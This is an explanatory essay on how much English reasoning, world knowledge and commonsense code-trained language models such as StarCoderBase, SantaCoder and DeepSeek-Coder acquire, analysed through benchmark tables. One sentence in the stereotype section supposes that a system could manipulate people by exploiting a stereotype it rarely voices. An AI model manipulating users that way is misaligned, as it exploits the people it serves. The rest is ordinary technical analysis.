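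Kojic and colleagues tested Seed-Coder alongside general models and their own Mellum 2. They used the versions tuned to follow instructions, without a separate reasoning phase. MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of MMLU questions, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions. Questions in both tests have four options, so random guessing would average 25%. The last two columns show scores on programming tests, EvalPlus for Python and MultiPL-E for seven other languages.

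| Model | Parameters | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond | EvalPlus | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder | 8 billion | 38.1% | 20.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 71.8% | 40.9% | 67.3% | 36.1% |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion, 2.5 billion active | 78.1% | 40.9% | 78.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 91.1% | 79.8% | 71.8% | 67.1% |

Seed-Coder beat Qwen3.5 on both programming tests but scored 53 points lower on MMLU-Redux, so a model can evidently be good at programming with very little general knowledge. The result also suggests that the subject of the English in the training data matters more than the amount. Seed-Coder was trained on a trillion tokens of web pages, several times the natural language in StarCoderBase's training data, yet its developers describe its general language understanding as limited. They blame a shortage of general knowledge and mathematical data,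 and note that the general model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Seed-Coder.

The table may understate Seed-Coder's world knowledge. Its GPQA score is below chance, but on a test of that length the shortfall could be bad luck. It also scored lowest of the models tested on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly, so it may have lost points for answering in the wrong format. JetBrains also ran these tests to present its own model. Still, a formatting problem would have to be severe to explain a gap of more than 30 points between Seed-Coder and OLMo 3, a general model of similar size.

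JetBrains has moved towards more general training data. The first Mellum (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, *Mellum*, 2025) is a 4-billion-parameter model built only to complete code as a programmer types. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly all from collections of code, but added Wikipedia to help it complete comments and string literals. They evidently thought the code didn't contain enough general English even for this narrow purpose.

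Mellum 2 is a coding model, but most of its training data was not code. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) describes it as "trained from scratch on natural language and code". Kojic and colleagues raised the share of code from 23% in the first phase of training, which was by far the longest, to 42% in the second and 59% in the third. Over the whole run, about 56% of the tokens were web and general text, 34% were code and 10% were mathematics.

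Even the 34% overstates the amount of source code, because it includes web pages that contain code and artificial examples such as written explanations of programs. Raw source files contributed about 958 billion tokens over three passes, or 9% of the total. Before instruction tuning, the model scored 70.9% on MMLU, close to the 71.8% of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Base*, JetBrains' Hugging Face page for the model, labels these scores as self-reported. The training data also included rewritten Wikipedia pages and artificial encyclopedia articles, so the model may not have learned its facts from code.

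### The data behind today's coding systems

Some recent models train mainly on code. *Seed-Coder* gives the training mixtures of two that started from random weights. OpenCoder's was 90% raw code and 10% code-related web pages, and DeepSeek-Coder's was 87% code and 13% English and Chinese text. A later section covers DeepSeek-Coder's commonsense scores. Other code models started from general models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder is a further-trained Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 started from a partly trained general model that had processed 4.2 trillion tokens.

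The strongest coding systems are now mostly general-purpose models. Pavlichenko and colleagues describe a shift towards such models in programming, and report that assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor either send requests to models from companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or use specialised code-completion models. *Seed-Coder* named two general models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, as the state of the art in mid-2025. The companies behind such models disclose very little about their training data, so outsiders don't know exactly how much of it is code. A high knowledge score from one of these systems therefore can't show what a model learns from code.

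## Can released code models reason in English?

StarCoderBase did poorly on MMLU's tests of factual knowledge, but a model can lack facts and still reason about the ones it is given. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase's reasoning with maths word problems and with HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University. The model did much better when it could write a program or work with symbols than when it had to reason in English sentences.

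### Two ways to answer a word problem

GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems. This invented problem is similar: "Mina has 4 boxes of 18 candles. She gives 15 candles to her sister, then buys twice as many as she gave away. How many candles does she have now?"

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains solved examples with the reasoning written out in English, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. A good response to Mina's problem would be: "Four boxes of 18 make 72 candles. Mina gives away 15, which leaves 57. She buys twice 15, or 30, so she now has 87." The model has to do the arithmetic itself, by predicting the right digits as text.

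In program-aided prompting, or PAL (short for Program-Aided Language models), the solved examples contain short Python programs, and the model writes a program too:

```python
candles = 4 * 18
given_away = 15
bought = 2 * given_away
answer = candles - given_away + bought
```

A Python interpreter, the ordinary software that runs Python programs, then works out that the answer is 87.

Both methods depend on reading the question correctly. "Twice as many as she gave away" refers to the 15 candles, not to the 57 that Mina has left. A model that misread this could still write a program that runs without errors, but the answer would be 171. The interpreter only prevents errors in carrying out the steps, such as 4 × 18 = 76.

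Li and colleagues gave each model eight solved examples. The answers are numbers with no options to choose from, so guessing would score close to zero. For the last column, the model wrote 40 programs for each problem, and the most common result counted as its answer.

| Model | English steps | One program | Vote over 40 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono (16B) | 2.6% | 13.1% | 22.4% |
| CodeGen-Multi (16B) | 3.2% | 8.6% | 15.2% |
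| StarCoderBase (15.5B) | 8.4% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 11.0% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.8% | 16.9% | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-33B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 50.3% |

### Understanding the question and carrying out the steps

StarCoderBase solved 21.5% of the problems by writing programs and 8.4% by reasoning in English. It must therefore have solved at least 13.1% by program but not in English, which is about three fifths of everything it solved by program. Unless many of those programs were right by luck, the model extracted the correct quantities and relationships from the English question but failed to work through the solution in English. Its score with English steps therefore understates how well it reads English.

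The program score is also only a lower limit on understanding, since a model can understand a problem and still write a faulty program. For example, the extra Python training that turned CodeGen-Multi into CodeGen-Mono raised the program score by 4.5 points and lowered the score with English steps by 0.6. More Python is unlikely to have taught the model much about the everyday subjects of the problems, such as candles and sisters, so the program score probably rose because the model got better at programming.

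It's less clear why StarCoderBase failed in prose. Switching to programs changes two things, because the interpreter does the arithmetic and the model writes its steps in a language it has seen far more of. LLaMA-13B got the same help with arithmetic but scored slightly lower with programs than in prose, perhaps because arithmetic wasn't its main problem or because its weak Python cancelled out the benefit. Giving StarCoderBase a calculator while it reasons in English would separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the language, as would having it predict the output of its own programs without running them. Li and colleagues report neither experiment.

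"StarCoder: may the source be with you!" concludes that StarCoderBase outperforms LLaMA-13B on GSM8K, but it compares StarCoderBase's score when writing programs with LLaMA-13B's score when reasoning in English. StarCoderBase also scores higher when both models write programs (21.5% against 16.9%). When both reason in English, LLaMA-13B solves more than twice as many problems. LLaMA-13B's English scores come from Meta's own report, so differences in the prompts may account for some of that gap.

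StarCoderBase's score of 8.4% on GSM8K when reasoning in English was reasonable for the time. GPT-NeoX scored 5.3%, and OPT, a general text model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, scored 4.0%. Most models of that generation were poor at multi-step arithmetic in prose, whatever their training data, but StarCoderBase could write code instead.

### StarCoderBase on HELM

HELM is named after *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, and covers many kinds of language task. Li and colleagues chose its reasoning tasks and left out those that involve programming. The tasks vary widely in how much English they contain:

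- Abstract symbols: the model matches strings to patterns or substitutes values for variables.
- Rules in English: the model reads invented rules, such as "If an animal is small and grey, it is noisy", and works out what follows about a particular animal.
- bAbI: short stories about who went where, like the one about Anna's keys.
- Dyck: the model completes a string of brackets. After `( [ { }`, for example, it should write `] )`.
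- MATH: competition problems, which HELM runs once with a direct answer and once with English steps.
- LSAT: logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, such as working out who can speak third at a conference.
- Legal support: the model reads a legal argument and picks which of two court cases supports it better.

The table compares StarCoderBase with GPT-NeoX, which is similar in size, and with the much larger OPT. For each task, the last column ranks StarCoderBase among all the models with a score.

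| Task | StarCoderBase (15.5B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | OPT (175B) | Guessing | StarCoderBase's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 44.0 | 20.4 | 22.5 | Low | 3rd of 16 |
| Rules in English | 21.0 | 16.7 | 24.8 | Low | 8th of 15 |
| bAbI | 50.4 | 46.8 | 50.7 | About 25 | Joint 5th of 16 |
| Dyck | 85.4 | 74.7 | 49.4 | Near 0 | 1st of 16 |
| GSM8K, English steps | 8.4 | 5.3 | 4.0 | Near 0 | 7th of 16 |
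| MATH, direct answer | 15.1 | 14.1 | 6.5 | Low | 3rd of 16 |
| MATH, English steps | 7.0 | 7.1 | 2.6 | Low | 6th of 16 |
| LSAT | 19.0 | 19.1 | 22.0 | 20 | 11th of 14 |
| Legal support | 53.2 | 51.5 | 53.2 | 50 | Joint 6th of 14 |

Only LSAT and legal support have an exact chance level, because each question has a fixed number of options (five for LSAT and two for legal support). On the other tasks the model writes its own answer. Random text would score almost nothing, but a model can get some answers right by copying something plausible from the question. Four of the text models scored between 19 and 21 on abstract symbols, which may be roughly what a model would score by shallow copying. The figure for bAbI is a rough estimate of the score from guessing when the expected kind of answer is known. Such guesses are often right because several of the 20 puzzle types ask yes-or-no questions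 and others have only a handful of possible answers.

On a Dyck problem with three kinds of bracket and four still open, someone who knew how many to close but chose the kinds at random would be right once in 81 attempts. StarCoderBase scored 85.4, the best of any model, ahead of OpenAI's much larger code-davinci-002 at 80.5. Programmers have to close their brackets, so StarCoderBase's training data contained billions of examples of this exact skill. A high Dyck score is weak evidence of reasoning in English, though. YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on English and Russian text, scored 63.3 on Dyck but zero on GSM8K and on both versions of MATH.

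### Where the high ranking comes from

Li and colleagues order the models by their average rank across the nine tasks. StarCoderBase comes fourth, behind two OpenAI models and Aleph Alpha's Luminous Supreme, and first among models with public weights. But it does best on the tasks with the least English, abstract symbols and Dyck. Its average rank over all nine tasks is 5.6, compared with 8.2 for OPT, the next best model with public weights. Without those two tasks, the averages are 6.6 and 7.6, so its lead shrinks by more than half.

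The scores show the same pattern. StarCoderBase beat OPT by 21.5 points on abstract symbols and by 36 on Dyck. On the four tasks made up mostly of ordinary English (rules in English, bAbI, LSAT and legal support), it never beat OPT but stayed within 4 points of it, which is a good result for a model less than a tenth of OPT's size.

StarCoderBase scored 23 points lower on the task with rules in English than on the task with abstract symbols, the largest drop of any model tested. Code-cushman-001, another code model, had the next largest drop, at 17.7 points. The two tasks contain different problems, so part of the drop could come from the English task being harder in other ways. However, the strongest OpenAI models scored higher on the English task, and OPT scored almost the same on both. This suggests that StarCoderBase and code-cushman-001 relied unusually heavily on having the problem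 in symbols.

The bAbI result is the best evidence that StarCoderBase could reason about a situation described in English. The model scored 50.4%, well above chance and far above the 7% scored by the best of Uchiyama and colleagues' small single-language models, discussed in a later section. However, the stories use a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, and tracking where Anna put the keys resembles tracking the value of a variable. The result therefore shows that StarCoderBase could follow simple English, but not that it could cope with varied prose.

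On LSAT, StarCoderBase scored a point below chance, but this doesn't show that it was worse than the others. Even OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which scored 50.6% on GSM8K, scored only 23.3% on LSAT. With a few hundred five-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the models' order on this task is probably mostly luck. Averaging ranks hides this, because it treats a gap of 0.1 points on LSAT the same as a gap of 5 points on Dyck.

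The legal support test, in which a model judges which case supports an argument, is slightly more informative because models can evidently learn to beat chance (50%) on it. Text-davinci-003 scored 62.2% and Cohere's Command model 60.6%. StarCoderBase scored 53.2%, so it showed little or no ability at the task. Its score would be two standard deviations above chance if the test had 1,000 questions.

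In a second comparison, on MATH, StarCoderBase scored 15.1 when it answered directly and 7.0 when it first wrote out its reasoning in English. GPT-NeoX also lost about half its score. The two strongest OpenAI models gained from writing out their steps, as did two models that had scored below 5 with direct answers. Every other model that had scored above zero with direct answers did worse with English steps, possibly because each extra sentence was another chance to make a mistake.

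### Does the mix of code and prose explain the results?

Li and colleagues speculate that StarCoderBase did well on HELM because its training data combined code with natural language. This is partly plausible, since the model was strongest on tasks that resemble code and would have needed some English to follow the questions. BLOOM had the second-best score on abstract symbols among models with public weights, at 30.4. It was built for 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, according to *Models*, a list from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM.

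BLOOM also counts against the conjecture. It had 176 billion parameters and trained on a mixture of code and prose, but it trailed StarCoderBase on six of the nine tasks and scored only 19.7 on rules in English. A mixture alone evidently doesn't guarantee good results. The amount of training could matter as much, since StarCoderBase trained on about twice as many tokens as GPT-NeoX. The comparison also favors StarCoderBase by leaving out LLaMA-13B, the text model that had beaten it on MMLU, reading comprehension and GSM8K with English steps. HELM had no results for LLaMA when Li and colleagues made the comparison.

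A proper test would require training at least three models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on prose, one on code and one on both. If mixing the two matters, the third model should beat the other two. If the code-only model did as well as the mixed model on Dyck and abstract symbols, code alone would explain those scores. A fourth model, trained on StarCoderBase's data without the Markdown files and issues, would show how much of the bAbI score depends on that text.

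*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compares two 2.6-billion-parameter versions of Huawei's language model PanGu, a text model from an earlier project and a model trained on a mixture of text and code. Without any solved examples in the prompt, the mixed model did better on most of the reasoning tasks, and it also beat a 13-billion-parameter text model. This supports the idea that adding code to prose can help with reasoning outside programming. But the comparison has no code-only model, so it can't show whether the prose was necessary, and the older text models may differ from the mixed one in other ways besides the lack of code. Later experiments, covered after the discussion of commonsense, did train models on 100% code.

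### Did SantaCoder beat GPT-NeoX?

SantaCoder would be a better test of what source files alone can teach, because its training data contained no repository text. Uchiyama and colleagues write that it outperformed GPT-NeoX on HELM. If so, a model with 1.1 billion parameters beat a text model 18 times its size, which would be strong evidence that comments, names and strings are enough for a model to learn to reason in English.

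The claim appears to be a mistake. In their report on SantaCoder, Ben Allal and colleagues tested it only on writing code and filling in missing lines of code, and they compared it with other code models, not with GPT-NeoX. HELM's documentation doesn't include the result either. Stanford CRFM lists SantaCoder among the models that HELM's software can run, but gives no score for it. In *Releases*, the notes on successive versions of HELM, Stanford CRFM announces new results for many models, including LLaMA and GPT-NeoX's smaller relative Pythia, but none for SantaCoder.

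Uchiyama and colleagues probably confused SantaCoder with StarCoderBase, which came from the same collaboration and did beat GPT-NeoX on seven of the nine HELM tasks. SantaCoder seems to have no published English reasoning score. HELM is unlikely to provide one, because Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards after June 1, 2026. Anyone can still run the tests, since SantaCoder and the HELM software are publicly available.

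The closest thing to an English test of SantaCoder is a docstring test in Li and colleagues' StarCoder report. The model writes the missing docstring for a Python function, and the BLEU score measures how many short sequences of words the docstring's first line shares with the programmer's original. SantaCoder scored 19.7 out of 100, close to StarCoderBase's 21.4 and above the 18.3 of InCoder, a Meta code model six times its size. SantaCoder could therefore describe code in English almost as well as StarCoderBase, without having trained on Markdown or issues. However, the functions came from public GitHub repositories, so some of the original docstrings may have been in its training data. A model can also write "Return the largest value in the list" without being able to solve a reasoning problem in English.

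## Do code models have everyday and social commonsense?

StarCoderBase could follow short English stories like the one about Anna's keys, but these stories require little commonsense. StarCoderBase's successors score well above chance on two tests that require more, though their training data included Wikipedia as well as code. The evidence on social commonsense is mostly indirect and comes from tests of stereotypes, a few sample conversations and some small models trained on mixtures of code and other text.

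### Four commonsense tests

These are invented examples, and the wrong answers in the real tests are usually harder to rule out.

| Test | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A woman cracks two eggs into a bowl and picks up a fork. She (a) beats the eggs, (b) combs the eggs, (c) plants the bowl, (d) cracks the fork. | 25% |
| PIQA | To dry wet shoes overnight, stuff them with (a) newspaper, (b) cling film. | 50% |
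| WinoGrande | Rosa lent Ingrid an umbrella because ___ had left hers at home. (a) Rosa, (b) Ingrid | 50% |
| Social IQa | Kai spilled coffee on the only copy of Mia's speech. How does Kai feel? (a) guilty, (b) proud, (c) sleepy | 33.3% |

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) describes PIQA as a test of physical intuition about everyday objects and Social IQa as a test of social and emotional reasoning. The sets they used range from 1,267 questions for WinoGrande to 10,042 for HellaSwag. Scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on HellaSwag and 1.1 to 1.4 points on the others, so a score 5 points above chance is very unlikely to be luck on any of them.

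Fan and colleagues compare the probabilities of the options, so formatting errors can't lower a score. But a model can get some answers right because certain words often occur together. "Beats" appears with "eggs" and "fork" in many recipes, so a model trained on recipes could pick the right ending even if it has learned nothing about what beating does to an egg. Word association is less helpful in WinoGrande, because both names fit the sentence equally well and the model has to work out which of the two women needed an umbrella.

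### Scores for StarCoder2 and SantaCoder

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, published the Open LLM Leaderboard, and an automated account copied the scores to the models' pages. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists scores of 64.1% on HellaSwag and 63.9% on WinoGrande for the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2. Hugging Face also lists scores for the 7-billion-parameter version and for SantaCoder.

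| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 25.6% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 51.9% | 59.2% | 41.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 64.1% | 63.9% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Assuming StarCoder2-15B guesses at random on every question it can't answer, it can answer about 52% of the questions on HellaSwag, 35% on MMLU and 28% on WinoGrande. Its raw scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the two commonsense benchmarks, are almost identical, but guessing alone gives 50% on WinoGrande and only 25% on HellaSwag. Familiar word combinations may explain part of the gap between the corrected scores, since they help more on HellaSwag.

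These results were not outstanding even in early 2024. *StarCoder 2 15B*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also gives the model 64% on WinoGrande, compared with 79% for a Google DeepMind model released a day later. The highest score it lists for any model is 89%. Epoch AI's *StarCoder 2 7B* page gives the smaller model 57%, about 2 points below the leaderboard's figure.

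The reference works in the training data may account for part of both models' scores. But Wikipedia contains more about treaties than about drying shoes, so it may have helped less with commonsense than with MMLU.

SantaCoder fits the question better because it was trained only on source files. Its scores on all three tests are consistent with guessing, and it solved none of the GSM8K word problems. The simplest interpretation is that a small model trained on 236 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript learned no commonsense that these tests could detect.

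But the SantaCoder run may have been faulty. The model wrote docstrings almost as well as StarCoderBase, so it had learned some English, and even modest knowledge of which words go together should help on HellaSwag. Hugging Face also tags SantaCoder as needing custom code, which makes the model easier to load incorrectly. I'd treat these scores as weak evidence until someone repeats the test, which would take little compute for a model this small.

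### DeepSeek-Coder and its text-first successor

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a larger set of code models from scratch, with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 10% of the 2 trillion training tokens (roughly 200 billion) were English text about code, from Markdown files and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Another 3% (roughly 60 billion) were Chinese articles unrelated to code. DeepSeek added these articles to improve the models' Chinese, but a model can sometimes use what it learns in one language to answer questions in another. The models' everyday knowledge in English could therefore come partly from the Chinese articles.

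Guo and colleagues tested the DeepSeek-Coder models on seven sets of maths problems, including GSM8K, with a form of program-aided prompting. The 6.7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7%, compared with 46.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which started from a general text model. The largest models were closer, with DeepSeek-Coder at 65.8% and Code Llama at 62.0%. Many of these problems require a little commonsense, such as knowing that candles given to a sister are no longer in the box. DeepSeek-Coder evidently understood enough everyday English to compete with a model built on general text, though it also wrote better Python, which may explain its lead.

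To improve their code model's grasp of natural language and mathematics, Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 by training DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a general text model, on another 2 trillion tokens. Because v1.5 started from that model rather than from the original DeepSeek-Coder, its English scores can't show what a model learns from code.

Even a direct comparison between v1.5 and the original 6.7-billion-parameter model couldn't isolate the effect of the general text on commonsense. v1.5 started from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which had already been pretrained, so it had more training in total. The developers also dropped a task used to train the original model, filling in a missing middle section of a file. An improvement on HellaSwag could come from the general text, the extra training or the dropped task.

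### What StarCoderBase learned about people

StereoSet tests whether a language model reproduces stereotypes, which also makes it a rough test of what the model has learned about people. Each item is a sentence with a gap and three possible completions. For example, the options for "The librarian was very ___" could be "quiet", which matches the stereotype, "loud", which goes against it, and "triangular", which makes no sense.

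StarCoder's developers report two percentages. The language-model score, lms, is how often the model gives a sensible completion a higher probability than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, ss, is how often it gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. A third measure, ICAT, combines the two:

ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

StarCoderBase had an lms of 86.18 and an ss of 55.53, which give an ICAT of 86.18 × (100 − 55.53) / 50 = 76.65. A model that always chose sensible words and favoured neither kind of stereotype would get 100.

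| Model | Sensible completions (lms) | Stereotyped completions (ss) | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 87.62 | 63.40 | 64.14 |
| CodeGen-Multi (16B) | 87.25 | 61.29 | 67.55 |
| StarCoderBase (15.5B) | 86.18 | 55.53 | 76.65 |

The lms results show that StarCoderBase had learned which words can describe people. It scored within 1.5 points of LLaMA-13B and far above chance, which is at most 67% because two of the three options are sensible. But this is weak evidence of social commonsense, because a model can reject "triangular" by knowing that the word describes shapes, without knowing anything about how librarians behave or feel.

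StarCoderBase's higher ICAT came entirely from its lower stereotype score, since its lms was slightly lower than those of the other two models. The developers argue that poor language modelling can't explain the low stereotype score, because the lms stayed competitive. That seems right, but a lack of social knowledge could still explain it. A model that had never encountered the idea that librarians are quiet could reject the unrelated word "triangular" every time and choose between "quiet" and "loud" more or less at random, which would give it an excellent ICAT.

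The text StarCoderBase trained on could also explain the result. In a repository, a librarian is likely to be a type of user who can add books to a database, and a programmer has little reason to mention whether that user is quiet. A model could have learned the stereotype from a few passages and still give it a low probability in most sentences, because its training data contained so many neutral passages.

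A second stereotype test, CrowS-Pairs, suggests that StarCoder did learn stereotypes, some as strongly as a general text model and others much less. The test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, so a model with no preference would score 50%. StarCoder scored 61.9% overall, and LLaMA-13B, a general text model, scored 67.8%. StarCoder matched LLaMA-13B on disability, at 81.7%, and was within 2 points of it on religion and sexual orientation, but scored 18 points lower on age and 8 points lower on gender.

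Asking for the stereotype directly would help to distinguish ignorance of the stereotype from a difference in the text. If the model gave "quiet" a high probability in "People often assume that librarians are ___" but not in "The librarian was very ___", it would know the stereotype but not apply it by default. This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation, because a system could exploit a stereotype that it rarely repeats.

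In a separate test with 10,000 prompts that often provoke offensive replies, a classifier flagged 0.42% of StarCoderBase's responses as toxic, compared with 0.74% for LLaMA-13B and 0.21% for CodeGen-Multi.

### StarCoder as an assistant

StarCoder's developers also tried to turn it into a technical assistant without instruction tuning, the extra training on example requests and replies that normally produces a chatbot. They put a long prompt before each request, which described a polite, honest and "emotionally aware" assistant and then gave example conversations. They adapted the prompt from one by the AI company Anthropic and added more programming examples. A few examples concern everyday matters, such as how many loaves a bakery has left or whether to have pizza or a burger for lunch.

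They describe the result as "somewhat capable yet brittle". When asked how to integrate a function numerically, StarCoder recommended software libraries and then wrote a short program. When asked to list the prime numbers between 20 and 30, it wrote a program that would find them but never gave the answer, 23 and 29. A human assistant would probably have realised that the person just wanted the numbers.

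The developers also gave StarCoderBase the opening of a GitHub issue in which someone reports running out of memory while training a text classifier. The model's reply began with "Hi", explained that the library wasn't at fault, and suggested freeing some memory or processing less data at a time. The model had trained on many such exchanges.

These examples show that the model could take on a role and keep an appropriate tone, but they reveal little about its social understanding, because the assistant prompt supplied much of the tone, the developers chose which replies to publish, and all the published requests are technical. The developers also report that the assistant sometimes got facts wrong or made offensive comments. A better test would be a request that mentions something personal, such as a user needing to fix a bug before leaving for a funeral. A considerate person would acknowledge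 the funeral and keep the answer short.

Chat versions of StarCoder, such as StarChat and OctoCoder, add little to this evidence because their developers fine-tuned them on example instructions and replies, which contain ordinary English. If one of these models responded kindly to a user who mentioned a funeral, it might have learned to do so from those examples rather than from code.

### Everyday plans written as Python

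A different approach is to let a code model express commonsense in code. Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, tested OpenAI's Codex on everyday plans. A plan in their data is a graph, in which each node is an action and each edge means that one action has to come before another. They wrote these graphs as Python classes. In the same format, a plan for repotting a houseplant could look like this:

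```python
class Tree:
    goal = "repot a houseplant"

    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        buy_bigger_pot = Node()
        lift_plant_out = Node()
        loosen_roots = Node()
        put_plant_in_new_pot = Node()
        # edges
        buy_bigger_pot.children = [put_plant_in_new_pot]
        lift_plant_out.children = [loosen_roots]
        loosen_roots.children = [put_plant_in_new_pot]
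```

The commonsense is in the edges, which give the order of the steps. The gardener can buy the pot before or after lifting the plant out, but has to do both before putting the plant in the new pot. The program would run just as well with all the edges reversed, so a model has to get the order from the English words in the identifiers.

Madaan and colleagues put 15 complete classes in the prompt, followed by a class that contained only a new goal, such as making green tea. Codex filled in the actions and the edges, and ordinary software converted its code back into a graph. In an easier version, the prompt also listed the actions, and Codex supplied only the edges. The researchers compared Codex with two GPT-3 models, Davinci and the smaller Curie, which received the same examples with the graphs written as plain text.

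| Task and measure | Codex | Davinci | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan: similarity to human wording (BLEU) | 25.2 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| Whole plan: graphs with the same shape as the human one | 53% | 64% | 15% |
| Edges only (F1) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 10.6 |
| Tracking objects through a process (F1) | 63.0 | 58.0 | 36.1 |

In the last task, the model reads a description of a process such as photosynthesis and records where each thing is after every step. For example, when the roots absorb water from the soil, the water's location changes from `"soil"` to `"roots"`. The researchers wrote each step as a function and each location as a string, so the task resembled tracking the values of variables.

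Codex beat Davinci by about 7 points at predicting edges, which is the best support for the paper's title. When writing whole plans, Codex used wording closer to the human versions, but Davinci's graphs more often had the right shape. T5, a text model from Google that was fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples of the task, beat both, scoring 75.7 on edges.

Codex began as a GPT-3 model, so its results don't show that a model can learn commonsense from code. It may have learned about plants and pots from prose, and learned from code only how to write the answer as a Python class. The main comparison also changes both the model and the output format, because Codex wrote Python and the GPT-3 models wrote plain text. Still, the results suggest that a test in English prose can underestimate what a code model knows about everyday life, just as GSM8K with English steps underestimated StarCoderBase's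 ability to understand word problems.

Giving the same Python prompts to StarCoderBase, which started from random weights, would come closer to answering the question. SantaCoder would be a better test still, because if it could order the steps for repotting a plant, it must have learned what it needed from comments, identifiers and strings.

### Does more code mean less physical commonsense?

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of code in training while measuring commonsense. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on nine mixtures, using three collections of web text in each of these proportions:

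| Code | Web text | Curated text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

The curated text included Wikipedia, scientific papers, StackExchange and books. For each test, the researchers calculated the correlation between the share of code and the score across the nine mixtures. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line as the share of code increased, and −1 would mean that they fell in a straight line.

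In the larger models, more code was associated with lower scores on PIQA (−0.77) and higher scores on Social IQa (0.51). HellaSwag scores also fell, but the paper reports the figures inconsistently. Its text gives −0.94 for the larger models, while a caption gives −0.80 for the larger models and −0.94 for the smaller ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains too few descriptions of physical events to teach physical commonsense, but that it may help with more abstract reasoning.

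The design can't separate the effect of code from that of the other text. Each time the share of code rises by 10 points, web text falls by 20 and curated text rises by 10. HellaSwag scores must therefore correlate with web text exactly as strongly as with code, but with the opposite sign. The results fit less web text lowering the scores just as well as more code lowering them. I think the loss of web text is the more likely cause, because web pages describe people cooking, cleaning and repairing things, and the mixture with the most code had less than half as much web text as the mixture with the least code.

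The Social IQa result is weaker. With nine independent results, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.67, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The correlations for HellaSwag and PIQA exceed that threshold, but the one for Social IQa does not. The nine results also aren't fully independent, because they come from only three web collections and three sets of proportions.

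Even if the rise in Social IQa scores is real, code may not have caused it. The share of curated text tripled at the same time, and that text included books, which often describe what people feel and why. Programmers seldom need to explain this in code.

The correlation of −0.94 also doesn't show how large the effect is, since a steady fall of half a point could produce it as easily as a steady fall of ten points. Commonsense scores didn't all rise and fall together in the smaller models, where mixtures that raised scores on the other commonsense tests tended slightly to lower WinoGrande scores, with an average correlation of −0.18. Researchers could isolate the effect of code by keeping the amounts of web and curated text fixed, adding different amounts of code, and training a control group on extra prose instead.

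## What happens when ordinary text is left out of training altogether?

A small model trained only on code learns almost no world knowledge, but it can still answer some English reasoning questions. The main evidence comes from *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2025), in which Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models from random weights on mixtures ranging from pure text to pure code.

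They stress a different result in their abstract, that adding code to ordinary text improved scores on English tests. That result doesn't show what a model can learn from code alone, because code might help a model use knowledge it gained from ordinary text without supplying that knowledge itself.

### Six mixtures of code and text

Each of the six models had 470 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of those tokens, and ordinary text made up the rest. The text came from a cleaned collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub files and StackExchange posts from it. The code covered 25 programming languages and came from The Stack, the collection used to train StarCoder.

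The researchers tested the models on 11 sets of English questions that they classed as reasoning, and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a factual question such as "Which river flows through Baghdad?", the model has to write "Tigris" itself, so guessing would score close to zero.

| Share of code | Ordinary text | Reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 billion tokens | Baseline | Baseline |
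| 25% | 150 billion tokens | 3.4% higher | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | 50 billion tokens | About the same | 31% lower |
| 100% | None | 18.3% lower | 86% lower |

These are relative changes, so a drop from 50 to 45 would count as 10%.

Removing the last 50 billion tokens of ordinary text caused most of the decline in scores. The model with 50 billion tokens of text kept 69% of the text-only model's knowledge score, while the model with none kept 14%. The first 50 billion tokens therefore added 55 percentage points and the next 150 billion only 31, so each token in the first group added about five times as much on average. Reasoning scores began to fall only when code made up more than 75% of the data.

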